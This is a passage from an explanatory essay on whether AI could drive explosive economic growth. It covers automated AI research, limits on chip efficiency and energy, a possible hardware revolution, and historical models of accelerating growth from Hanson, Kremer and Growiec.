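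The best hope of escaping the limit is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To change the condition, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller tests. Companies already extrapolate from small models, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some important improvements make little difference at small scale.

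Training time may limit software progress as much as the supply of chips does. The largest training runs can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would have to train models much faster or improve existing ones without retraining them from scratch, and it is unclear how far either approach can go.

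### Research that still needs people

Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In his model, AI research consists of many complementary tasks. AI progress combines gains in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do.

An explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that need people never reaches zero, but an explosion is still possible if that share shrinks quickly enough. For AI research, this confirms the earlier calculation about partial automation, in which the speed of automation mattered more than whether it was ever completed.

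Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute.

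On this basis, capability is at 3.45 times the required rate, while efficiency barely exceeds it, at 1.07 times. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only how he chose the ranges.

The result for capability is the weaker of the two. It is based on 96 test tasks and on the assumption that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes a person. But choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

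### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far each was automated. It hasn't published the list of categories or the separate ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

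The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI took over exactly 26% of staff time and people moved to the remaining 74%, the company would get about 35% more research done. The total gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people still lead, but the index doesn't measure it.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, software alone can produce a singularity only if the product of three quantities exceeds one: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the increase in capability at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on Ho and colleagues' work combining AI test scores. The increase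 in research effort therefore has to be at least 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, so AI progress wasn't yet accelerating by itself. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

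The estimates behind this verdict could be too low or too high. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure for staff productivity is what employees believe, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point, below either threshold. Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also takes compute.

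The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. Anthropic published a comparison of research decisions in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies benefit from reporting impressive figures, but such a steep rise in compute is hard to explain unless researchers find the tools useful.

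GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### From better AI to a larger economy

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might improve only some kinds of AI work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result. Progress would then speed up for a while, in what they call a growth spurt, until the parts of training that AI can't improve became the bottleneck.

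An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at mathematics, programming and improving algorithms without getting much better at work whose results are slow to appear or hard to judge. AI research would then speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy.

Growiec's hardware limit would apply even to a broad acceleration. An explosion in software could move the economy very quickly towards the most that its existing machines can produce, but the economy would then need more machines to keep growing. Compute probably wouldn't stay fixed for long, because a company whose AI was improving that fast would have good reason, and probably the money, to buy more chips.

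## What would a hardware revolution be, and what limits it?

When compute is scarce, firms can buy more of the machines they already use or look for a better kind. Growiec's hypothetical fourth stage begins when someone finds a much better kind, but by 2026 nobody had shown a machine that clearly qualifies. Ordinary chips could still become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the best of 2023, but many other machines have little room to improve. Growth would then depend mostly on how quickly an economy can build more machines.

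### The fourth stage

Growiec and colleagues write hardware in this stage as:

X = ζN + K + ωM

One unit of the new machines, M, does the work of ω existing machines, K, where ω is far above one. Because M does the same job as K, firms stop replacing K as it wears out, and M gradually takes over. Growth then settles at a permanently higher rate.

For this to work, ω has to measure a machine's performance per dollar. A computer that is a thousand times as fast but costs a thousand times as much has an ω of one and leaves growth unchanged. The theory also barely distinguishes a revolution from ordinary progress, because it counts a faster chip as more hardware. Six or seven successive doublings in performance per dollar would count as ordinary investment in K, but the same gain in one step would count as a revolution, even though long-run growth would be the same.

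M also has to run AI, because otherwise software would become scarce again. The formula used earlier to measure the hardware limit can also measure the software limit. If hardware grows a thousandfold and software stays fixed, output rises only 2.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.6, or 7.4-fold at 0.83. If AI can run on M, software grows along with M. M doesn't have to be made of silicon. Growiec and colleagues count the Jacquard loom of 1804, which followed instructions on punched cards, as an early programmable machine.

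A shortage of compute is expected to attract research because it makes better machines more profitable. That research could produce a new source of energy, a large gain in energy efficiency, or computers that each do much more work. But high prices also reward companies for expanding production with existing technology. A chipmaker facing strong demand can earn a great deal by building another ordinary factory, with much less risk than developing an untested technology.

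### Is compute already scarce?

Buyers had trouble getting enough hardware in 2026, and memory chips were the clearest case. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, the contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. AI servers use high-bandwidth memory, which takes up more manufacturing capacity than ordinary memory, so the shortage spread to phones and personal computers.

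Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027. Maruccia also writes that output would have to grow by 12% a year for two years to close the gap, but will probably grow by 7.5%. The 60% and 12% figures can't describe the same market, because two years of 12% growth add only 25%, and supply that meets 60% of demand has to grow by 67% to meet all of it. The 12% may refer to memory of all kinds.

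The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). The chairman of SK Group, which owns the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Both men's companies sell memory and benefit when customers fear running out, but a fivefold price rise is hard to explain without a real shortage.

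Electricity constraints take longer to resolve. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. This is less than 2% of the world's electricity, but it is hard to get a large supply to one site. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight.

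Companies want much more compute and plan to spend heavily on it. TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* reports a Korean broker's forecast that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, 60% more than the year before. The figure is third-hand, so it is only a rough guess. That investment would be about 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 60% a year, it would exceed today's world output in about ten years, so it can't keep growing at this pace.

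The shortage of 2026 means only that AI companies want more chips than factories can supply at the old price. It is not yet the scarcity that Growiec's theory predicts, where compute becomes the bottleneck once machines do all the thinking. At that point, doubling the stock of machines would roughly double output. The computing power of the world's AI chips has recently doubled every seven months, but world output has kept growing by about 3% a year.

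Investment can also end the shortage. Manufacturers know how to build more memory factories, and most of the new ones should open in 2027 or 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, already warns that the industry could end up with too much capacity. Transmission lines take longer, but engineers know how to build those too. A shortage requires a breakthrough only when spending more no longer adds much supply, for example because chips have become as efficient as physics allows and there is no affordable electricity left to run more of them.

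### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Most chips erase it constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit releases heat of at least:

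E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip of 2023, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one calculation on 16-bit numbers. That is around 250 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit, but a calculation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an ideal chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a calculation on 4-bit numbers. A 16-bit calculation needs about 16 times as many. If switching a transistor erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000 times the Landauer minimum.

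Chips of the present kind can't close all of that gap. At the minimum energy, random heat would keep flipping the bits, so a reliable switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times as much. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues add the two costs:

energy per calculation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches, C the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy used by the wires to a quarter, but below about 0.1 volts complex circuits become too unreliable to be practical. With mid-range values for every quantity, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

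Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from the plausible range for each quantity, which gave a central estimate that chips could become 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so gains of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite possible. Chips sold since 2023 have already achieved some of this gain.

Progress in energy efficiency has also slowed. Ho and colleagues cite work by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his co-authors, who found that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but about every 2.7 years after that. Growiec and colleagues apply the faster pace to all of the past 60 years. At the slower pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. Chips would take 17 years to achieve the 85-fold gain that would let a fully automated economy double every ten days.

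Moving data is a large part of the energy problem. In Ho and colleagues' figures for current chips, fetching one bit from memory takes about 33 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation. A more efficient calculating circuit saves little if the chip still has to fetch most of its numbers from distant memory.

Reversible computing could avoid the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. It also moves electric charge gradually enough to recover most of the energy. In principle it can do any calculation an ordinary computer can, though it needs extra memory for intermediate results. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a substantially different chip design.

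The drawback of reversible computing is that it is slow. In the simplest reversible circuits, cutting the energy wasted per calculation to a tenth makes each calculation take ten times as long, so a data centre would need ten times as many chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If reversible chips cost the same, replacing one H100 with ten of them would add $270,000 to the chip bill and save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible computing will make economic sense only if chips become far cheaper relative to power.

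### Quantum computers, nanotechnology, solar cells and fusion

Growiec and colleagues name four possible breakthroughs in a footnote and add that a hardware revolution might instead come from something nobody has imagined. The only evidence they offer is a quantum computing experiment from 2019.

**Quantum computing** reduces the number of steps needed to solve certain problems. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. With enough reliable qubits, it could factor large numbers or simulate molecules much faster than any ordinary computer. The gain would be more modest for searching an unsorted list, where a million items would take roughly a thousand steps instead of up to a million.

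In the 2019 experiment, Google's 53-qubit machine took 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough. The calculation had no practical use. In 2024 Google showed that adding qubits to its error-correction scheme reduced errors, a requirement for building a large machine.

Neither result speeds up the ordinary multiplication that takes up most of an AI model's running time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Limits of Quantum* (2008) that quantum computers would be much faster at a few kinds of problem but only slightly better at most others. Quantum computers are programmable, but they don't meet Growiec's condition for M unless someone finds a quantum method for running AI efficiently. They might still help chemists find better materials for batteries or chips.

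**Nanotechnology** would speed up general computation if it produced smaller switches or wires that waste less energy. Carbon nanotubes are one candidate. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their ceiling, so nanotube chips could in principle exceed it. In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. This showed that a nanotube chip can work, but not that anyone can manufacture one to compete with chips like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

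The word "nanotechnology" also covers the more ambitious idea of machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. These could lower the cost of almost any kind of hardware, including computers. Living cells show that molecular machinery can build complicated things, but nobody has made a general-purpose assembler.

**Better solar cells** would provide more electricity but wouldn't make computers faster. A typical new panel turns a little over a fifth of sunlight into electricity, and laboratory cells that combine silicon with a second material have reached about 35%. Even a perfect panel would produce less than five times as much power as today's, so better conversion alone can't be a revolution on the scale that Growiec describes. Cheaper panels could matter more, and panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

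**Fusion** could supply steady power in places with little sun or land. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. By 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to customers.

Solar cells and fusion plants can't execute AI programs, so they can't be M. Growiec's basic equations leave out energy, so cheap power would have no effect in them.

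Cheap energy would also do little to reduce the cost of compute at present. On Ho and colleagues' figures, free electricity would reduce the five-year cost of owning an H100 by only 9%. If the price of the chip fell to $3,000, electricity would be half of that cost, and a new energy source would be much more valuable. Long waits for transmission lines suggest that power could limit the number of data centres before it becomes a large part of their cost.

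### Are the limits already close?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that many important technologies are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors, pumps, batteries, hydroelectric plants and power lines often work at about 90% efficiency. Messages already cross the world at close to the speed of light. The fastest supercomputers are about ten times slower than the trend of 1993 to 2013 would have predicted. Vinding argues that an economy needs many kinds of tools, so the ones that can no longer improve will hold back those that can, though he doesn't conclude that growth will soon stop.

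A simple example supports him. Suppose an economy uses half its energy for computing and half for motors that are 90% efficient. If chips become 207 times as efficient and the motors become perfect, total energy use falls by 55%, and almost all of the remaining use goes to the motors. The economy can then do a little over twice as much with the same energy as before.

But his examples come from machines that engineers have already perfected. In theory, a heat pump that warms a house to 10°C above the outdoor temperature could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock, an essential step in mining, is about 1% efficient. A new method can also make an old limit irrelevant, as when email let people send messages without depending on the speed of postal trains.

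Physical limits on energy efficiency don't set a firm limit on ω as long as machines cost far more to build than to run. A robot that costs a tenth as much to build has an ω of ten even if it uses as much electricity as before.

The most important reply to Vinding is that an economy can grow by adding machines that are no better than the old ones. Growiec's fully automated economy keeps growing at a steady rate even if its machines never improve. A world that had reached every limit on efficiency could still build twice as many factories. Vinding answers that expansion without efficiency gains would be expensive compared with past growth, and that energy production would have to grow as fast as the economy. These constraints make a continually rising growth rate much less likely, but they don't rule out fast, steady growth.

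### Machines that build machines

Growth of this kind depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. If robots could build chip factories, power stations and more robots, the supply of workers would no longer limit construction. Unlike a quantum computer, such robots would increase every kind of computing and all physical production.

By 2026 robots did much of the welding in car factories, and chip plants moved silicon wafers automatically. But no group of machines could make a complete copy of itself without people. The number of industrial robots has been growing by about 12% a year, which doubles it every six years. That rate may be a poor guide to future growth, because most of those robots repeat a few fixed movements. A robot that could do most factory jobs for less than a worker's wage would sell much faster.

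Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, so very fast copying is physically possible. But they use simple raw materials and don't make anything like a microchip, which needs extremely pure materials and equipment from many countries.

Growiec's model already lets machines produce more machines, but it leaves out the time it takes to build them. In the equations, money invested today adds a working machine today. A new machine with an ω of 85 would therefore let the economy double within ten days of its invention, before anyone could build the first factory to make it.

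Construction time is easy to add. If a machine starts work T years after the investment, the long-run growth rate g satisfies:

g = s × ω × a × e^(−gT) − δ

As before, s is the savings rate, a is the output of an ordinary machine and δ is depreciation. The new term, e^(−gT), appears because the economy grows during construction, so machines that start work today were funded from the smaller budget of T years ago. The table uses the earlier example of a fully automated economy that saves 25% of output, loses 5% of its machines a year and would grow by 25% a year if construction were instant.

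| Construction time | Doubling time with ordinary machines | Doubling time with machines 85 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years | 10 days |
| 3 months | 3.0 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 4.2 years | 6 months |
| 5 years | 5.9 years | 1 year |

Construction time slows ordinary fast growth only moderately, but it matters far more for a singularity. Large projects now take two years or more to build, so even a machine 85 times as productive wouldn't let the economy double "in days, not years" unless factories could also be built within days. Robots that work around the clock could shorten construction, but concrete would still have to set and new equipment would still need testing.

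Materials are another obstacle. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*, objects that today's economy can't simply grow to 30 times its size, because the world doesn't have enough of the resources the economy now uses. At 25% growth a year, it would reach that size in about 15 years. By then it would have to switch to more plentiful materials and recycle far more, which is a problem for software as much as for hardware.

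Energy sets a more distant limit. If data centres used 30% more electricity each year, in about 16 years they would use as much as the world now generates. In about 55 years, they would use as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Making chips 207 times as efficient would delay each date by about 20 years.

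## What does the past record of growth suggest?

World output has never grown by 25% a year, but before 1800 it had never grown by 3% a year either. If growth has jumped before, another jump is more plausible.

Growth has certainly accelerated at some point in the past. If income per person had always grown by 2% a year and had reached $40,000 in 2000, a person in the year 1000 would have lived on about a hundredth of a cent a year. Growth must therefore once have been much slower. Researchers disagree about whether it sped up in a few jumps or continuously, and whether either pattern is any guide to growth this century.

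### Growiec's five revolutions

*Accelerating Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2022) lists five technological revolutions: cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital. The cognitive revolution was the emergence of modern human thought among hunter-gatherers. *Accelerating Growth in the Past* (Growiec, 2022) classes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as energy (hardware) revolutions and the other three as learning (software) revolutions. Each opened a new dimension of development, such as population, scientific knowledge, GDP or useful data, and growth then accelerated by orders of magnitude.

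Software and hardware revolutions alternate in this list, so the next one should be a hardware revolution, as the last step of Growiec's argument requires. But the pattern depends on the choice of eras. The 2018 version of Growiec's theory had only four eras and did not give the scientific revolution its own. Without it, the industrial revolution directly follows the agricultural revolution, and the alternation disappears.

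Changing the measure from one era to the next is a bigger problem. If we measure farming societies by population, industrial ones by GDP and digital ones by data, growth will seem to jump at every change, because each new measure tracks something that started small and then grew quickly. Growiec also uses a single measure for all eras, "aggregate human control", but control has no natural unit.

### Hanson's growth modes

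Robin Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes long periods of steady growth separated by sudden switches. He measures growth by the size of the economy, using population as a proxy in the earliest era.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 0.08% | 7 |
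| Industry | About 15 years | 4.7% | 10 by 2008 |

Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it about 60 times as fast again. Hanson writes that a third jump of similar size would make the economy double every week to every month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by his figures of 250 and 60 gives a longer range, from about three weeks to three months. Even doubling every three months would make the economy 16 times larger in a year.

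He estimates when this might happen by counting doublings. If every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next switch is already overdue. He also considers a more speculative era, the growth of animal brains before humans, which lasted for 16 doublings. If the industrial era lasts as long, he expects the next switch by about 2075, although six more doublings at 15 years each would take until nearly 2100. Because these estimates range from already overdue to nearly 2100, the method is little help in predicting the timing.

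Hanson's reasoning about what would cause the next jump in growth is more useful. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in any one of them can't transform the whole. But wages make up about two-thirds of all income, so he concludes that the next jump will probably come from machines that replace human thought, which is also Growiec's view. Growiec and colleagues also consider radical nanotechnology a candidate for a hardware revolution, but Hanson expects little from it. It would only lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which makes up less than 10% of American GDP. The two views are compatible, because in Growiec's theory a hardware revolution has its large effect only after machines have taken over the thinking.

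### Curves that reach infinity

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which growth speeds up continuously. As Sandberg explains, it assumes that a larger population has more inventive people, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology produces more food. The population then grows until income per person is back at subsistence, so people become more numerous instead of richer. The result is:

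growth rate of population = c × population

Here c is a constant, and the equation is the explosive one from earlier with an ε of 1. Kremer supported it with evidence from regions that rising seas had cut off from each other after the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, and finally Tasmania, the smallest. This is good evidence that larger populations invent more, although the sample is very small and the regions differed in other ways.

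The equation implies that world population, which grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, would become infinite about 50 years later. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. At today's population of more than eight billion, Kremer's rule would give growth of about 5% a year. The actual rate is below 1%, because people in richer societies have fewer children.

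David Roodman fitted an explosive curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks that could speed up or slow down growth. His central date for infinite output is 2047. In *Global Growth Perspectives in a World of Digital Innovation and AI*, Growiec (2023) compares this with an OECD forecast of ordinary exponential growth until 2060. Growth already seems too slow for the 2047 date. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity that year, output would grow by 4.8% in 2026 if ε is 1, and by 9.5% if ε is 0.5. Random shocks can account for the actual growth rate of 3%, but slow growth also pushes the date back.

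Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a related idea about computing. In the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. New knowledge in turn depends on that computing power multiplied by the resources that people devote to computing, which he assumes grow exponentially. This gives:

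W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

The c's are constants, t is time and W₀ sets the scale. The growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially, but knowledge never becomes infinite. The growth rate rises only because the model assumes that resources grow. If resources stay constant, the same model gives steady growth. If they grow by 3% a year with the economy, the growth rate of knowledge doubles every 23 years.

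Kurzweil predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. An H100 GPU cost about $30,000 that year and performed about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so $1,000 bought about 1/300 of what he predicted. Consumer graphics cards were better value but still fell far short. Computing had become much cheaper since 2005, but not at the increasing pace his equation requires.

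### How reliable is the historical evidence?

Hanson bases his case on two jumps in the growth rate, one about four times as large as the other. He calculates the growth rate for hunter-gatherers from two population figures, 10,000 people about two million years ago and four million at the start of farming. He assumes growth was fairly steady in between, but nobody could tell from those figures whether there was a boom or collapse that lasted 100,000 years.

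The early output figures have a related weakness. Hanson's figures for the past 7,000 years come from Bradford DeLong, who inferred early incomes largely from population growth because no statistics exist. If a model that ties output to population fits these figures, part of the fit comes from how DeLong estimated them.

Historians of technology also disagree about which changes count. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that Robert Ayres found five technological transformations between 1770 and 1983, but it reserves the term "production revolutions" for agriculture and industry, since nothing else had such broad effects. *Industry 4.0?* compares other schemes. The economist Robert Gordon treats computers as part of a third industrial revolution, and Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, adds a fourth for AI and cloud computing. Growiec groups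 computers, AI and cloud computing into one digital revolution. Hanson doesn't think computers started a new era, because they did not visibly change the growth of world output.

The most serious objection is that growth stopped accelerating in the middle of the twentieth century. In the figures of the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output grew by nearly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% after that, so Hanson understates the slowdown when he describes growth from 1950 to 2003 as relatively steady. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* suggests that the peak may be behind us. World output grew nearly eightfold between 1950 and 2003. Its growth rate fell over that period, when it should have risen nearly eightfold with an ε of 1, or almost threefold with an ε of 0.5.

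### The defenders' replies

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives the best reply. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas and still more output. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Output could no longer increase the number of inventors as quickly, so growth stopped accelerating. If AI can do the work of inventors, more output can pay for more AI inventors, which restores the loop.

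This explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. But the curve was accurate only while the loop worked, so it can't predict when the loop will start again, and Roodman's 2047 is no longer meaningful as a forecast. The argument now depends on whether AI can replace human researchers, which the record of past growth can't settle.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says that if history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes with very little acceleration within them, he thinks his conclusions about the future would still look about right, though the arguments would be somewhat weaker. That seems fair, since two sudden jumps would still show that growth rates can change enormously, but would give no reason to expect the next change at any particular time.

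Some defenders also think economists dismiss explosive growth too easily. Sandberg describes a paper that calls a model of knowledge plausible only if knowledge is above zero at every past date and finite at every future date. Only steady exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a model can be accurate for a few decades without working for all time.

He also reviews a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources interact. Growth is explosive at first, and the early record reveals little about which of three futures will follow. If resources run out, population levels off and probably falls. If recycling improves in time, the explosive phase lasts longer. If population becomes large while resources remain plentiful, it keeps growing at an increasing rate but never becomes infinite.

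### The case for slower growth

People are still the main source of new ideas, and their number will probably stop growing this century. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion. As population growth slows, the workforce grows more slowly, which directly slows the growth of total output. Eventually the number of researchers also grows more slowly, which slows the growth of output per person.

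The same rate of progress takes more researchers than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, but productivity growth had not risen. The percentage by which each researcher raised productivity therefore halved about every 13 years. This measure doesn't account for a 1% improvement being worth more in a richer economy, but it is the right one for predicting percentage growth.

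Nordhaus estimated that American productivity grew by 1.3% a year after 1949. If that took 4.3% annual growth in research effort, each 1% increase in effort raised productivity by about 0.3%. If research effort grows by only 1% a year in future, productivity growth would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. The ratio of 0.3 is also far below one, the threshold for explosive growth from better ideas alone, so even automated research would need a growing stock of machines to keep the whole economy accelerating.

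Jones attributed about four-fifths of the growth in American output per worker from 1950 to 1993 to more schooling and a rising share of people working in research. Neither can increase forever, and he expects growth to slow as they level off. China and India can still train many more researchers, which might delay the slowdown for decades.

Gordon thinks the slowdown has already begun. The World Economic Forum's *Have we dodged secular stagnation?* (2018) summarizes his view that the century after 1870 was unique, because inventions such as electricity and piped water changed nearly every part of life. A household can install running water only once. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) adds that, in Gordon's view, the effects of those inventions have faded since 1972 and computers haven't replaced them. *The Post-Growth Challenge* lists "headwinds" he expects to slow growth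 further, including an ageing population, inequality and debt.

Gordon's description of the past is more convincing than his forecast. He is right that the digital technologies of the past fifty years have raised output less than electricity did, but they left most thinking to people, so his evidence is a weak guide to the effects of machines that could do all of it. The same is true of Bloom and colleagues' results, because having few new ideas per researcher matters much less if the number of researchers can double every year.

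### Why Growiec expects GDP to slow

Growiec accepts much of the case for slower growth, so he expects world GDP growth to slow once population levels off, even while digital growth continues. In *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*, an Obserwator Finansowy interview from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, he gives two reasons why GDP growth and digital growth might diverge.

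The first is the bottleneck of human thought, which education can widen only so far because the brain has a fixed capacity.

The second is what GDP measures. He says GDP is "largely a measure rooted in physical actions", so growth in data and computing may not translate into GDP one for one. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when yield per hectare stopped being a good measure of the economy because most of the new value came from outside farming. The comparison is only partly convincing. People paid for cloth and steel, so their value showed up in incomes and prices. If people also pay for digital services, GDP already includes them, and if they don't, the value of those services is hard to measure.

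Growiec nevertheless considers lasting stagnation unlikely, because continued digital growth could bring AGI or a hardware revolution. His estimate depends mainly on his confidence in full automation, so someone who doubts that AI will ever do every essential task should consider stagnation more likely. A slowdown in the next decade would fit both his forecast and Gordon's, so it would not show who was right about the rest of the century.

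### Forecasts of faster growth

Growiec now expects advanced AI much sooner than he did in the interview, when he thought AGI more capable than people would probably not arrive within 20 to 40 years. The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a growing consensus that transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, is "approaching fast". The dates it collects range from 2027, in two well-known scenarios by AI forecasters, to 2047, in a survey of AI researchers. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026.

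Growiec and Prettner keep to the earlier forecast of 20% to 30% growth a year after such AI arrives. The 2047 date matches Roodman's only by coincidence, since it comes from researchers' opinions about AI and his comes from a curve fitted to ancient and modern output.

These are forecasts about AI and can't be read as probabilities of faster growth. A median date of 2032 means an even chance that the AI will exist by then. Someone who also gives that AI a 40% chance of raising world growth above 20% within ten years must put the probability of such growth by 2042 at 20% or more. The chance that the AI would raise growth this much matters as much as the chance that it will exist, and depends on construction times, energy and how many tasks still need people.

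The wording of the question matters just as much. The researchers who gave 2047 were estimating when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey, the median estimate for when machines could fully automate every *occupation* was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the respondents had no settled view. Growiec's tenfold acceleration requires full automation in practice, so the later date is at least as relevant to his theory.

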